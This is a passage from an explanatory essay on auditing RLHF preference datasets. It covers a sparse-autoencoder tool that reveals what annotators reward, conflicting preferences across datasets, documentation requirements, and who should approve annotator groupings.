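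*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes gathering the options from many people, to make the list more objective. AI agents can also suggest options. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents reanalysed ten published papers and produced 1,857 options. A validation step rated only 952 of them valid, and 281 invalid. Simson and colleagues identified the choices that matter most almost as well from a random 1% of their versions as from all of them, so finding those choices may take much less computation than running every version.

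### Finding out what a dataset rewards

The company may also want to know what its pairs will teach a model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a tool that finds this out without a list of features to look for. It works as follows:

1. The tool takes the embeddings of both responses in a pair and subtracts one from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair.
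3. A language model reads examples of each feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another checks the description against new pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

Movva and colleagues applied the tool to seven widely used datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. They also matched 60% of annotators' explanations, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features that didn't apply. The tool found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Findeis and colleagues' method.

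The main finding is that preferences conflict across datasets. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points on Arena, where voters often chose harmful content over a refusal. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM didn't. Developers who mix these datasets may be training on contradictory signals.

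Some preferences could also mislead a model. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. The examples suggest that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, but a reward model could learn to penalise it even when it is relevant.

When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 Arena pairs that rewarded unsafe answers, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no clear loss in its other abilities. This is strong evidence that the tool can locate the pairs behind a problem. They also chose to overrule the people who voted, which is easy to defend for illegal requests but harder for some others.

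The tool would suit steps 2 and 4. The company could run it on both versions of its data and see whether one rewards warnings more than the other. The tool can also estimate how preferences vary between annotators. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

The tool holds length constant by default, so the medication company would have to turn that setting off to study brief and detailed answers. With only 32 features for a whole dataset, a need that affects 2% of pairs may not get a feature. The tool also works from the responses alone, so it could miss a need that appears only in the question.

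### What dataset documentation asks for

*Datasheets for Datasets* sets out questions for dataset creators about how they made, distributed and maintained their data. It advises against automating the answers, because the questions are meant to make creators reflect. The same applies to the record in step 1. A language model could quickly fill in the column on who is merged, but then nobody at the company would have thought about it.

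NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI research conference, now requires every submission to its datasets track to include "Responsible AI" information in a standard machine-readable file. The listed fields include how people annotated the data, how many annotations each item has, the annotators' demographics, the preprocessing, and known biases and limitations. None of the fields is specifically about grouping, so a team could enter "k-means, 100 clusters" under preprocessing without saying which people the clusters group together. The requirement also doesn't cover datasets that companies keep private.

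Outside audits can fill part of the gap. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares public preference datasets after labelling every sample by task, difficulty, language, safety and the quality of the prompt and responses. With labels like these, a developer could break down the changes in step 2 by language or difficulty. But the labels describe the texts, not the needs of the people who wrote them.

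Four more entries would cover most of what is missing: the variables that define the groups, the size of the smallest group, the people it merges, and the share of preference pairs that change under another grouping, broken down by need.

### Who should approve a grouping

After all six steps, the company may still have two groupings that serve different people well. No test can determine whether hesitant writers' lower satisfaction should count against the assistant. *Whose?* lists several ways to settle such questions, including regulation, professional standards, leaving them to designers, involving users in the design and giving users control.

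Developers are the easiest people to have check a grouping, because they understand the settings and can decide in an afternoon. But they have an interest in the result, and they may have no experience of the needs involved.

Affected users know what it is like to depend on the answers. Finding them takes time and money, particularly if they are ill or few, and those who volunteer may not be typical. Some affected people aren't users, such as a man whose daughter asks about his medicines.

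A representative panel has a better claim to speak for the public, but it is expensive to recruit, inform and pay. It can also leave out the people who matter most to a decision. If 2% of the population has kidney disease, a random panel of 100 has a 13% chance of including nobody with the disease, and will usually include only one or two people who have it. Weighting the members can't restore a view that nobody on the panel holds. The company could reserve seats for people with rare needs, or have the panel hear from them before the panel decides.

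The choice also depends on why people's judgments matter. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority. For groupings, the first role would leave approval with the developers. The second would be a reason to choose whoever knows most about the question, such as pharmacists on the danger of bleeding. Under the third, developers couldn't overrule a panel just because they disagreed with it.

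It makes sense to let developers approve groupings that change few pairs for any known need, and to let pharmacists set the warnings every answer must contain. A panel that includes affected users could decide the remaining cases, such as how to treat hesitant writers.

Users can judge what a technical setting does even if they don't understand the setting itself. Few could say whether κ should be 50 or 200, so asking them directly would mostly produce guesses. The company could instead show them the answers a person would get under each grouping, say how many people would gain or lose, and ask which they would accept.

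The objection still has some force, because whoever picks the examples can steer the decision. Drawing the examples at random from the pairs that changed would help, as would a separate draw for each known need so that rare needs appear. The panel should also be able to ask for more examples.
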